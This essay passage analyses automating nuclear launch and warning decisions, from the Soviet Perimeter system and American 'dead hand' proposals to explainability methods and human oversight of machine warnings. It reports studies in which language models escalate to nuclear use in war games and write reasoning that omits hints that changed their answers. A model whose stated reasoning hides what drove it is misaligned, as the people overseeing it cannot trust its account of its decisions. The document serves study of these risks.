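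*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records Viktor Surikov's testimony that he and his staff designed the trigger. He said that two senior officials approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, and it never went into service. Surikov is a fairly good witness on this point, because an engineer has little reason to deny that the military adopted his design. But the record is the interviewer's summary, written from notes, and if Surikov meant that the military never installed the sensors, Thompson's second step is wrong too.

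*Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of a history by the journalist David Hoffman, supports Surikov's main claim. Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic system and left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, commenting on Thompson's article, instead describes a single man with a launch button, a difference that matters because three officers can argue with one another.

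Even Perimeter's starting date is uncertain. KPBS (2009) gave it as 1984 in a radio interview with Thompson, while Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry, gives 1986. The evidence that Perimeter still exists is better. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty, and Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a news report in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, discusses its modernisation. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed claims that its central component uses AI, but stresses that its capabilities are unknown.

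### Why a state would want it

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. Surikov also said that well-informed Soviet officials did not believe their communications, control systems and missiles could survive an attack well enough to respond. A government in that position will be tempted to strike first or to launch on warning.

Thompson reports that Yarynich and another Russian source said Perimeter was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching too soon. On this view, automation gave leaders more time to decide, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real.

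Some writers think Perimeter was also meant to deter the United States from targeting the Soviet leadership. That is harder to believe, because Moscow kept the system secret for years, and it could not deter an adversary that did not know it existed. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders if they trusted it.

A government can get similar protection by telling commanders in advance when they may fire. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. An enemy who killed the president would still have faced officers with the authority to respond. But delegation also allows more people to start a nuclear war without a leader's order. Perimeter reduces that danger in peacetime, because its crew has no authority until the sensor readings and the loss of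 the communications link meet the set conditions. Officers with delegated authority have to judge for themselves whether such conditions are met, but they can also consider things that no sensor measures.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the president too little time to decide. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry one out. This goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, which waits for nuclear explosions and then leaves the decision to people. The American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, which amounts to launch on warning with no person making the final decision.

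Lowther and McGiffin compared their proposal with three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they would face the same time pressure and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three, and acknowledged limits to their own idea, since a program cannot master nuclear war by practising it over and over, as it can the board game Go.

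Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the system in more detail. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would process warnings faster and show the president the response already chosen that best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. The software would then match an attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. At each step that used AI, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would be brought in if they disagreed.

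Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this avoids giving AI the authority to decide. In automatic mode, however, software would judge whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled, so their claim is hard to accept. The attack simulated on NORAD's displays in November 1979 was the kind a list of scenarios would contain. Algorithms of different designs could all have classified it as real if they took their data from the same faulty computer. Manual mode is easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, and rehearsing these choices in peacetime would help even without AI.

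A month after the original article, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that it exaggerated the threat. Over a long distance, a Russian hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, can threaten ports but not an air base in Nebraska, and cruise missiles fired from submarines have endangered Washington for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia developed such weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

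O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the data it would receive. Before a war, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood American sensors with misleading signals. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the satellites and communications links that carry the data. Unlike a Go program, which always has the exact position of the pieces, a command system under attack could be working from false information. Engineers could design it to ignore missing or strange data, but O'Brien asked how it would then do better than the people it replaced.

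O'Brien also quotes a 1970s IBM training document stating that a computer must never make a management decision because "a computer can never be held accountable". The reply suggests cheaper ways to make sure that someone could still give an order. The United States could rely on mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, or send submarines to sea with a letter of instructions for use if the government had been destroyed. These measures directly address the fear of decapitation, but they do less for land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy while the president was still deciding.

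### Are automated threats more credible?

Automation might also appeal to a state that wants to frighten others. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly make a threat more believable by removing the state's ability to back down.

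*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, people kept control of the weapons. In the other, Russian AI would launch them automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

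The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Study | Respondents | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | Support for NATO action | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12 points higher | Lower; strong opposition 20%, up from 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
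| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | No significant change; about 39% either way | 9 points lower | No significant change |

In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the first study's statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might allow someone to override the computer. In the third study, each politician read both versions in random order, which made better use of a small sample.

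The results for the politicians matter most because this group is closest to the people who would decide. They only partly fit the theory, since automation made the politicians less willing to confront Russia but did not make them think a nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible explanations: the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or backing down before a machine may be easier to explain to voters, which was already part of the theory. In August, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarised the experiments by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The politicians were more willing to back down, but they did not find the automated threats more credible.

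The effect could well be smaller in a real crisis. Respondents had confirmation that the system was switched on, while a real government would have to consider that Russia might be bluffing or have kept an override. Even with that confirmation, 42 to 47 per cent of the public in the first study supported crossing Putin's line.

Any gain in credibility also brings a greater risk of accident. The threat works because nobody can stop the launch, so nobody could stop it after a false alarm either. If a state left such a system on for a 30-day crisis and its sensors gave one false alarm every ten years on average, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 0.8 per cent. With one false alarm a year, it would be about 8 per cent. The trigger in the experiment would probably produce more false alarms than a missile-attack warning, because NATO might well move strike aircraft in a crisis without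 intending to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the danger and do not recommend such systems. But they point out that fear of an accident may make the other side back down, so a reckless government might see the risk as an advantage.

### When two automated systems react to each other

The usual analogy for the danger of automatic retaliation is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. The market recovered, but there would be no chance to recover from a nuclear exchange.

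A military version could begin with precautions. Suppose two states each have software that raises the readiness of their own forces by one step whenever the other side's forces become more ready, and that each response takes ten seconds. One side starts its bombers' engines because of a sensor error. The other side's software detects this and prepares its mobile missiles, which the first side's software then detects. After 100 seconds, each side has reacted five times. By Blair's timetable, American crews would still be making their first assessment. Both programs would have followed their rules correctly, so testing either one alone might not have revealed the danger.

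Automatic launch on warning would be worse, because a false alarm on one side would produce a real attack on the other. The second system would then detect real missiles, so its safeguards against false alarms would not help. If each system gave one false alarm every ten years and both were always on, an accidental war would begin about once every five years. Two systems like Perimeter would not set each other off as easily, because each would wait for explosions on its own territory and then for its crew to decide.

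No public record shows two nuclear command systems reacting to each other in this way. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 set off precautions on one side only, and people had time to cancel them. The stock market shows that such loops can happen, but trading firms let their programs act without human approval, whereas nuclear states could require a person to approve each rise in readiness.

States have the best reason to let software act on its own in missile defence, where a delay of seconds can make an interceptor useless. A nuclear launch has no comparable deadline, since submarines can retaliate later, unless a government insists on firing its silo-based missiles before they are hit. A mistaken launch could also kill millions of people, while a mistaken interceptor shot would, at worst, destroy an aircraft. Software good enough to control interceptors may therefore be far from good enough to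 control nuclear missiles, even if it uses the same sensors and classifiers.

O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons and missile defences together could make a first strike possible. Better automated defences could increase that fear and so make a system like Perimeter more appealing.

### Language models as advisers

O'Brien opposed an American dead hand but wanted AI to help intelligence analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. If software had connected such reports sooner, American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, would have learned that nuclear warheads were probably already there.

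Advice about what to do next is riskier, and researchers have begun to test how language models handle it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in invented crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

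Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model made concessions or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had credible reputations. A state that automated its threats to make them more credible might therefore get a very different reaction from an opponent advised by such a model than from the politicians Schwartz and Horowitz studied.

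Time limits changed the results. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to three-quarters. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A test without time pressure could therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model would give during a missile warning.

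*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) is much larger but simpler. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

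In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when told that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

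The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreeing only 43 per cent of the time. Some of this variation arose because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and left the models' usual randomness on. Reducing the randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. A staff officer who asked only once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

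These results can refute the claim that a model would never recommend nuclear use, and they show which changes in wording or time pressure affect its answers. They are much weaker evidence of what a model would contribute in a real crisis. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that one side had to win, whereas an adviser answers to a person who can ask questions and reject the advice. Jensen and colleagues' models had to choose from a fixed list, which could have left out a better answer. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the scenarios, so a high rate of nuclear threats does not by itself show that the advice was bad. The 21 games are also limited evidence of how often any particular outcome would recur, given how much the benchmark answers varied between runs.

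Payne argues that simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. It found that the models could be more aggressive, but the exercise had no nuclear options. Developers replace models quickly, so any government that planned to use one would need to test that version with the instructions and data its staff would give it.

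### Would any government hand over the decision?

Many observers regard automated launch as a distraction because no leader would give up personal control over the most important choice a government can make. The Soviet case supports this view if Surikov is right that the Soviet Union rejected a finished design for an automatic trigger even though it feared decapitation. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control, though Schwartz and Horowitz did not think Russia had made such a pledge.

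The argument is convincing for a peacetime government, but less so for one that is losing a war or expects its leaders to be killed. Some former Soviet officials said that the trigger was in service for use in a crisis, and they may be right. Lowther and McGiffin also propose automatic mode for a crisis, when a president might accept risks that would seem absurd at other times.

A government can also keep the final decision but hand much of the judgment behind it to machines. Ryabikhin reports that the designers of Russia's warning satellites originally planned a visual channel so that operators could help evaluate a possible attack, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion. The system now raises the threat level automatically. Operators can still dispute a warning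 over a separate channel, but by then it has already gone out.

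## Why a machine's threat assessment is hard to explain

To dispute an automatic warning, an operator has to know how the system reached it. The operator can usually find this out if the system follows a fixed rule. For example, if an alert sounds whenever an infrared signal stays above a brightness of 300 for three scans in a row, readings of 320, 335 and 350 explain the alert, and it would not have sounded if any one of them had been 299.

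Satellites that look for wildfires have traditionally worked in a similar way. Flames give off extra mid-wave infrared compared with longer thermal wavelengths, so engineers can write rules about that contrast. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes a neural network that instead learns to find fires from images in a single infrared band. The network takes up less than a megabyte so that it can run on a satellite, but even a file that small can hold about 250,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

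A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, passes the totals through a simple function and repeats the process layer by layer. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. Anyone who has them can redo the arithmetic exactly, but no single weight stands for a fact such as "the radar agrees", and a list of multiplications gives an officer no reason to believe or doubt the result. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) uses pictures of cats to illustrate how a network's processing differs from human reasoning. A person looks for whiskers, ears and a tail, while a network may rely on scattered patches of the image that mean nothing to a human viewer.

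*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the same shift in military decision-support software, from the intricate decision trees of early systems to models that learn patterns from data. Hand-written code can be hard to understand too. In 1979, NORAD's engineers could not reproduce the fault that put a simulated attack on its displays, even though they had the program's code. But they could search that code for the step that had gone wrong, whereas a trained network may contain no single faulty step.

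### An alarm with 94 per cent confidence

Suppose a fusion model combines infrared and radar data, and an operator's screen shows "attack, 94% confidence". The operator would want to know which sensor produced the high score, what would have changed it, and whether the model's training data included anything like this input, but could not learn any of this from the score.

Software could answer the first two by rerunning the model with some of the data removed. The table gives invented results for two situations that produce the same score.

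| Data given to the model | Radar has found almost nothing | Radar has found the same missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared and radar | 94% | 94% |
| Infrared only | 90% | 90% |
| Radar only | 5% | 90% |

Removing the radar data lowers the score by only four points in both situations. In one, the warning comes almost entirely from the infrared satellites, and sunlight could have caused it. In the other, two kinds of sensor each point to an attack, as dual phenomenology requires. Only the radar-only run reveals the difference. (A well-calibrated model would rise far above 94 per cent when two independent sensors agreed, but a trained network may not.)

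*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the general problem of judging whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model behaves for a particular input. One common test, comprehensiveness, removes the parts of the input that the explanation identifies and measures how far the model's score falls. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those parts and measures how much of the score remains. The paper shows that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

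They conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Their own example is American lenders, who are legally required to give the principal reasons for refusing someone credit, even if a model made the decision. An officer applying dual phenomenology needs to know whether each sensor would support the warning by itself, so a sufficiency test on each sensor fits best.

### Which inputs mattered

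Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a result. SHAP, a widely used method, averages the effect of adding an input to every combination of the others. If the model in the example gives a score of 1 per cent with no data from either sensor, SHAP credits infrared with 89 points and radar with 4 when radar has found almost nothing. When radar has found the same missiles, each gets 46.5. The shares always add up to the 93 points between 1 and 94, but this does not show that the credit has gone to the right inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to produce shares that add up to the total pass a test of whether they do so trivially.

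Two inputs are easy to handle, but an image has thousands of pixels, so other methods take shortcuts. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) point out that LIME ignores correlations between inputs, and propose a version that learns these correlations. A rocket's speed and altitude change together, so standard LIME, which varies them independently, could test a missile classifier on flights that no rocket can make.

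For images, attribution usually produces a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a classifier gives a whaling ship a score of 28 per cent as a training ship and 20 per cent as a military patrol boat. A heat map shows that the ship's harpoon has raised the military score, so the operator can discount it.

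Researchers have doubted such maps for years. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, report that Adebayo and colleagues found maps could stay much the same when the model's internal numbers changed. Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels, retrained the models and found that several methods did little better than chance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes another team that trained a model to make its maps unreliable.

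The latest results are not much more encouraging. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one set of pictures, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In another set it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first set performed much worse once the watermark stopped being a clue, which shows that they had relied on it. But five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained on pictures without watermarks.

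The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. They might therefore have highlighted the harpoon because of its sharp outline, and a similar map might highlight a glint on a cloud whether or not the glint had caused a missile warning.

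Poolpol and colleagues tested methods of making heat maps of breast scans by removing the most highlighted patches and measuring how fast a classifier's confidence fell. When they painted the patches black, all the methods performed about as well as picking patches at random. When they removed the patches from the network's calculations instead, every method beat random choice and two stood out. The 94 per cent example has the same problem, because software could represent missing radar data as zeros, as ordinary noise or as a radar that is switched off, and each might give a different score.

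Explanation methods designed for photographs may work even less well on radar images. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found that, on satellite radar images, these methods highlighted areas that were too diffuse and had trouble covering the whole target.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results with the effects of artificially changing 116 features inside a language model. The importance SHAP assigned to a feature correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its effect and had no reliable relation to the effect's direction. A crew given an explanation with the same weakness could learn that radar had mattered but not whether it had raised or lowered the threat score.

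### Similar cases, uncertainty and the origin of data

Example-based explanation shows the operator past cases that resemble the new one. The software usually compares the patterns that inputs produce inside the network, and might report that a track looks most like three satellite launches and one missile test. An operator can judge that more easily than a heat map. But resemblance does not prove that those cases led the network to its answer. To test that, developers would have to remove them from the training data, retrain the network and check whether the score changed. This is impractical for every warning, and shortcuts that estimate the effect can be unreliable for large networks. The nearest examples to a mass nuclear attack would also be simulations, because no such attack has occurred.

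An uncertainty estimate can show the operator that an input is unfamiliar. Developers may produce one by training several networks from different starting points and measuring how much their outputs differ, or by calculating how far the input lies from the training data. They can test either method by leaving one type of missile out of the training data and checking whether the uncertainty rises when the system is shown that type. Networks often fail such tests by giving high confidence scores to inputs unlike any in their training data.

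A record of where data came from may be more useful to a crew than an explanation of the model. The Defense Innovation Unit requires such a record in its space-threat software. Software can label every item of data with the sensor, the time and each processing step. If NORAD's test data had carried such a label to the displays in November 1979, officers could have identified the attack as simulated at once. A record might also show that an intelligence report of an imminent attack rested on the same satellite warning the crew was already assessing, so that nobody counted the warning twice.

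Engineers can test these records by sending marked data through the system and checking that the marks are still there at the end. A single faulty step can remove them, as happened in March 1980, when a radar site's computer treated a simulated target as real.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, which looks much more like the explanation an officer would want. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates the answer, one fragment of text at a time. The written reasoning may guide the answer, or it may be a plausible explanation for an answer the model reached another way.

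To test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Another way of grading the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall, so the rates depend partly on the grading method.

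The model acknowledged the hint least often, 35.5 per cent of the time, when the hint was that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is worrying for early warning because a model might receive an earlier assessment along with new sensor data and repeat the earlier conclusion. If its reasoning mentioned only the new data, a crew could mistake the repeated conclusion for new evidence.

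Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. In their experiments, the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. For some models, other tests classed more than half of this reasoning as faithful. One such test replaced the reasoning with three dots to check whether the answer changed. When one model answered the same question 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt would mention a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90 per cent. Repetition made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata.

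The distinction is sound, but it would not help a crew with time to read only one answer. If the reasoning leaves out the faulty sensor that produced the warning, it can mislead the crew as badly as a false account would.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead tested whether a model uses the steps it writes down by changing its internal activity. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, solve puzzles by looking up a chain of invented facts and writing down each step. They then replaced its internal activity at one written step with activity from a version of the puzzle in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should have changed to one particular alternative, and it did so 76.9 per cent of the time.

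The usual test, editing the written text, gave 88.2 per cent on the same puzzles, so it overstated how much the model relied on its steps, most of all on the easiest puzzles. For a smaller model the rate was 54.8 per cent, falling from 68 per cent on two-step puzzles to 30 per cent on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that written reasoning becomes more faithful as models improve, but they compared only two models, and Young found no clear relation with size across 12 models. None of these experiments gives a rate for the strongest models of late 2026 or for a missile warning.

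In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what would change a model's behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After an AI agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. They then gave another agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the results of such edits. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

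Training models on the results of these experiments helped them predict their own behaviour, even in unfamiliar settings. But the most direct method was still to change the input and run the model again. Software could test a missile warning the same way if the altered data were realistic.

### Four kinds of opacity

People can have access to every weight in a model and still not know why it gave a particular result. Better explanation methods may reduce this opacity.

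Opacity of the data means not knowing what the model learned from. *A Proposal for a Fast Infrared Bursts Detector* (2024), a plan to detect flashes in the sky that may occur only a few times a year, illustrates this. Its designers started with rules about the shape of a signal and noted that a neural network would have to learn from simulated bursts. They would test the rules on simulated bursts too, but a reader can inspect a rule and question the assumption behind it. With the network, the reader would have to look for that assumption in thousands of training examples.

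A secret or proprietary system can be opaque to its users even if it is simple. Giving people access to the system would remove this kind of opacity without any new science. Wood and colleagues had to make educated guesses about some military systems because the designs are classified. They also describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, and complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

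A state's warning system is also opaque to its rivals, and explanations written for its own crews don't change that. In a crisis, governments signal to each other through what they do with their forces. One might keep its bombers on the ground to show restraint, or put a few in the air to show resolve without starting a war. A signal works only if the other side infers the right intention, so a government chooses it by imagining how people there will understand it. If software makes the first assessment, the sender cannot know which movements raise the threat score, or whether restraint lowers it. SIPRI notes that AI may be good at predicting where a missile will land, because physical laws govern its flight, but worse at inferring intentions from actions.

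A state has some reason to hide its system's thresholds from a rival, which could otherwise stay just below them. But a rival kept ignorant is more likely to assume the worst. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising. A similar problem arose without AI in 1979, when Brezhnev learned of NORAD's false alarm from newspapers and could not observe the checks that had stopped it.

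### Reliability or explanation

Explanation might matter less if a system had a good enough record. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz (2024), who defends deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. Human judgment is opaque too. Petrov gave several reasons for rejecting the 1983 warning, but nobody can check which of them determined his decision.

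This argument is convincing for frequent tasks such as sorting ordinary tracks, where crews can measure a classifier's errors without knowing how it works. It fails for a mass attack, since there has never been one to test a system on. Tamburrini adds that even an accurate system makes some errors, and that one false report of a nuclear attack could be catastrophic. People must therefore verify the result, and they need an explanation they can understand to do so.

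The same reply applies to people, since nobody has tested officers on a real attack either. But a commander can question an officer, who can also consider facts that no sensor measures. Copies of one model will also make the same mistake at every command post, which different officers are less likely to do. These are good reasons to keep people in the chain, though they do not show that people explain themselves accurately.

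Explaining a system's warnings cannot make up for not knowing how reliable the system is. A fully accurate explanation of the 1983 false alarm would have identified the cause as a bright infrared signal near the American missile fields, but it would not have shown that the signal was sunlight. Explanations are most useful for exposing errors that people can recognise, such as test data mistaken for real data or a warning that rests on one sensor. To catch other errors, a crew needs evidence from outside the model.

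### Reading an explanation in time

In Blair's timetable, crews have three minutes for the first assessment and the president has at most seven to decide. The median length of the reasoning in Young's experiment ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading it would take between two and a half and twelve minutes. Even the shortest median would leave a crew about thirty seconds to check anything.

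A model's final answer is shorter than its reasoning and may omit what influenced it. Using a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A crew that read only the final answer would usually have missed the hint that changed it.

A fixed display would be much quicker. As soon as an alarm appeared, software could run the model on each sensor's data separately and show "infrared alone 90%, radar alone 5%, unfamiliar input, live data". An officer could read that in seconds and call the radar site. The display would cover only the questions its designers had anticipated, but the questions that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were about as simple as the ones in this example.

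Tamburrini warns that checking a machine's assessment could use up whatever time automation had saved. According to SIPRI, even people who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to assess its output properly when a decision is urgent. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that researchers rarely test whether explanations help their users.

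## Whether people can check the machine

Governments that use AI in their armed forces usually promise to keep a human in the loop. This means a person must approve an action, but that person may have no way of finding a mistake. To be a real check, the person needs information from outside the system, time to use it, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and confidence that nobody will punish them for refusing. A person can still approve an action when any of these is missing.

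### How approval becomes a formality

In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could compare their displays with the sensors and with what NORAD's staff saw. An officer who sees only a model's threat score has nothing to compare it with, so their approval provides no evidence that the score is right, and approval from a second officer looking at the same screen adds little.

Blair's timetable gives crews three minutes for the first assessment. If a radar site takes 90 seconds to answer and a faster procedure leaves the officer only 60, the officer will have to decide from the score alone. A warning confirmed this way would still appear in the log as confirmed by a person.

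A competent operator knows how the machine tends to fail. Petrov knew this in 1983 because he was an engineer who knew the new satellites well. An operator who has only seen a system work may be able to recognise an attack but not a fault.

People can have formal authority over a machine but get to use it too late. Operators of Russia's warning system can dispute an automatic warning only after it has gone out. Officers may also fail to use the authority they have. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the American cruiser fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, hitting one. Shortly before a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, on a contact that crews had treated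 as an incoming missile.

According to the investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order might not have saved the first jet. But the cruiser had also targeted a third jet as a possible threat, and it would have fired again if the crew had not held back.

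Rules can make it much safer for crews to agree with the machine than to disagree. STRATCOM's 2011 rules for theatre warning treat a missed missile as a worse failure than a false report. That may be sensible when troops only need to take cover, but it would be dangerous if crews applied the same priority to warnings of an attack on North America.

An invented example shows how careless review lets more false alarms through. Suppose software gives one false alarm every ten years, and a person who reviews alarms properly rejects 90 per cent of the false ones. One false alarm a century would get through. If the person reviews only half the alarms properly and approves the rest unread, one would get through about every 18 years. Even a careful reviewer may reject some real warnings. If the software alone misses 1 per cent of attacks and the reviewer rejects 5 per cent of real warnings, about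 6 per cent of attacks would be missed.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine has not flagged it. An early-warning operator could report a false track as an attack, or miss a real launch because a filter discarded it.

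Trust in the machine is often reasonable at the start. Someone who checks a system that is right 999 times out of 1,000 will nearly always find nothing wrong, and after months of this, it is hard to keep checking carefully.

Repeated false alarms can have the opposite effect. In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately restricted a system that warns controllers about low-flying aircraft, because it produced too many nuisance alerts. The Board listed this decision among the contributing causes.

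False alarms do not always lead people to ignore warnings, however. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found little sign that this made controllers neglect the true ones. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar displays and had often acted before the alert sounded. Because they had this independent information, they did not have to choose between trusting the alerts and ignoring them.

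Missile-warning crews are in a harder position because, although they can learn from experience which routine tracks are false, every alarm of a nuclear attack they have ever heard of was also false. Harold Brown feared that experience of false attack alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and no amount of routine work will correct that.

### What experiments have found

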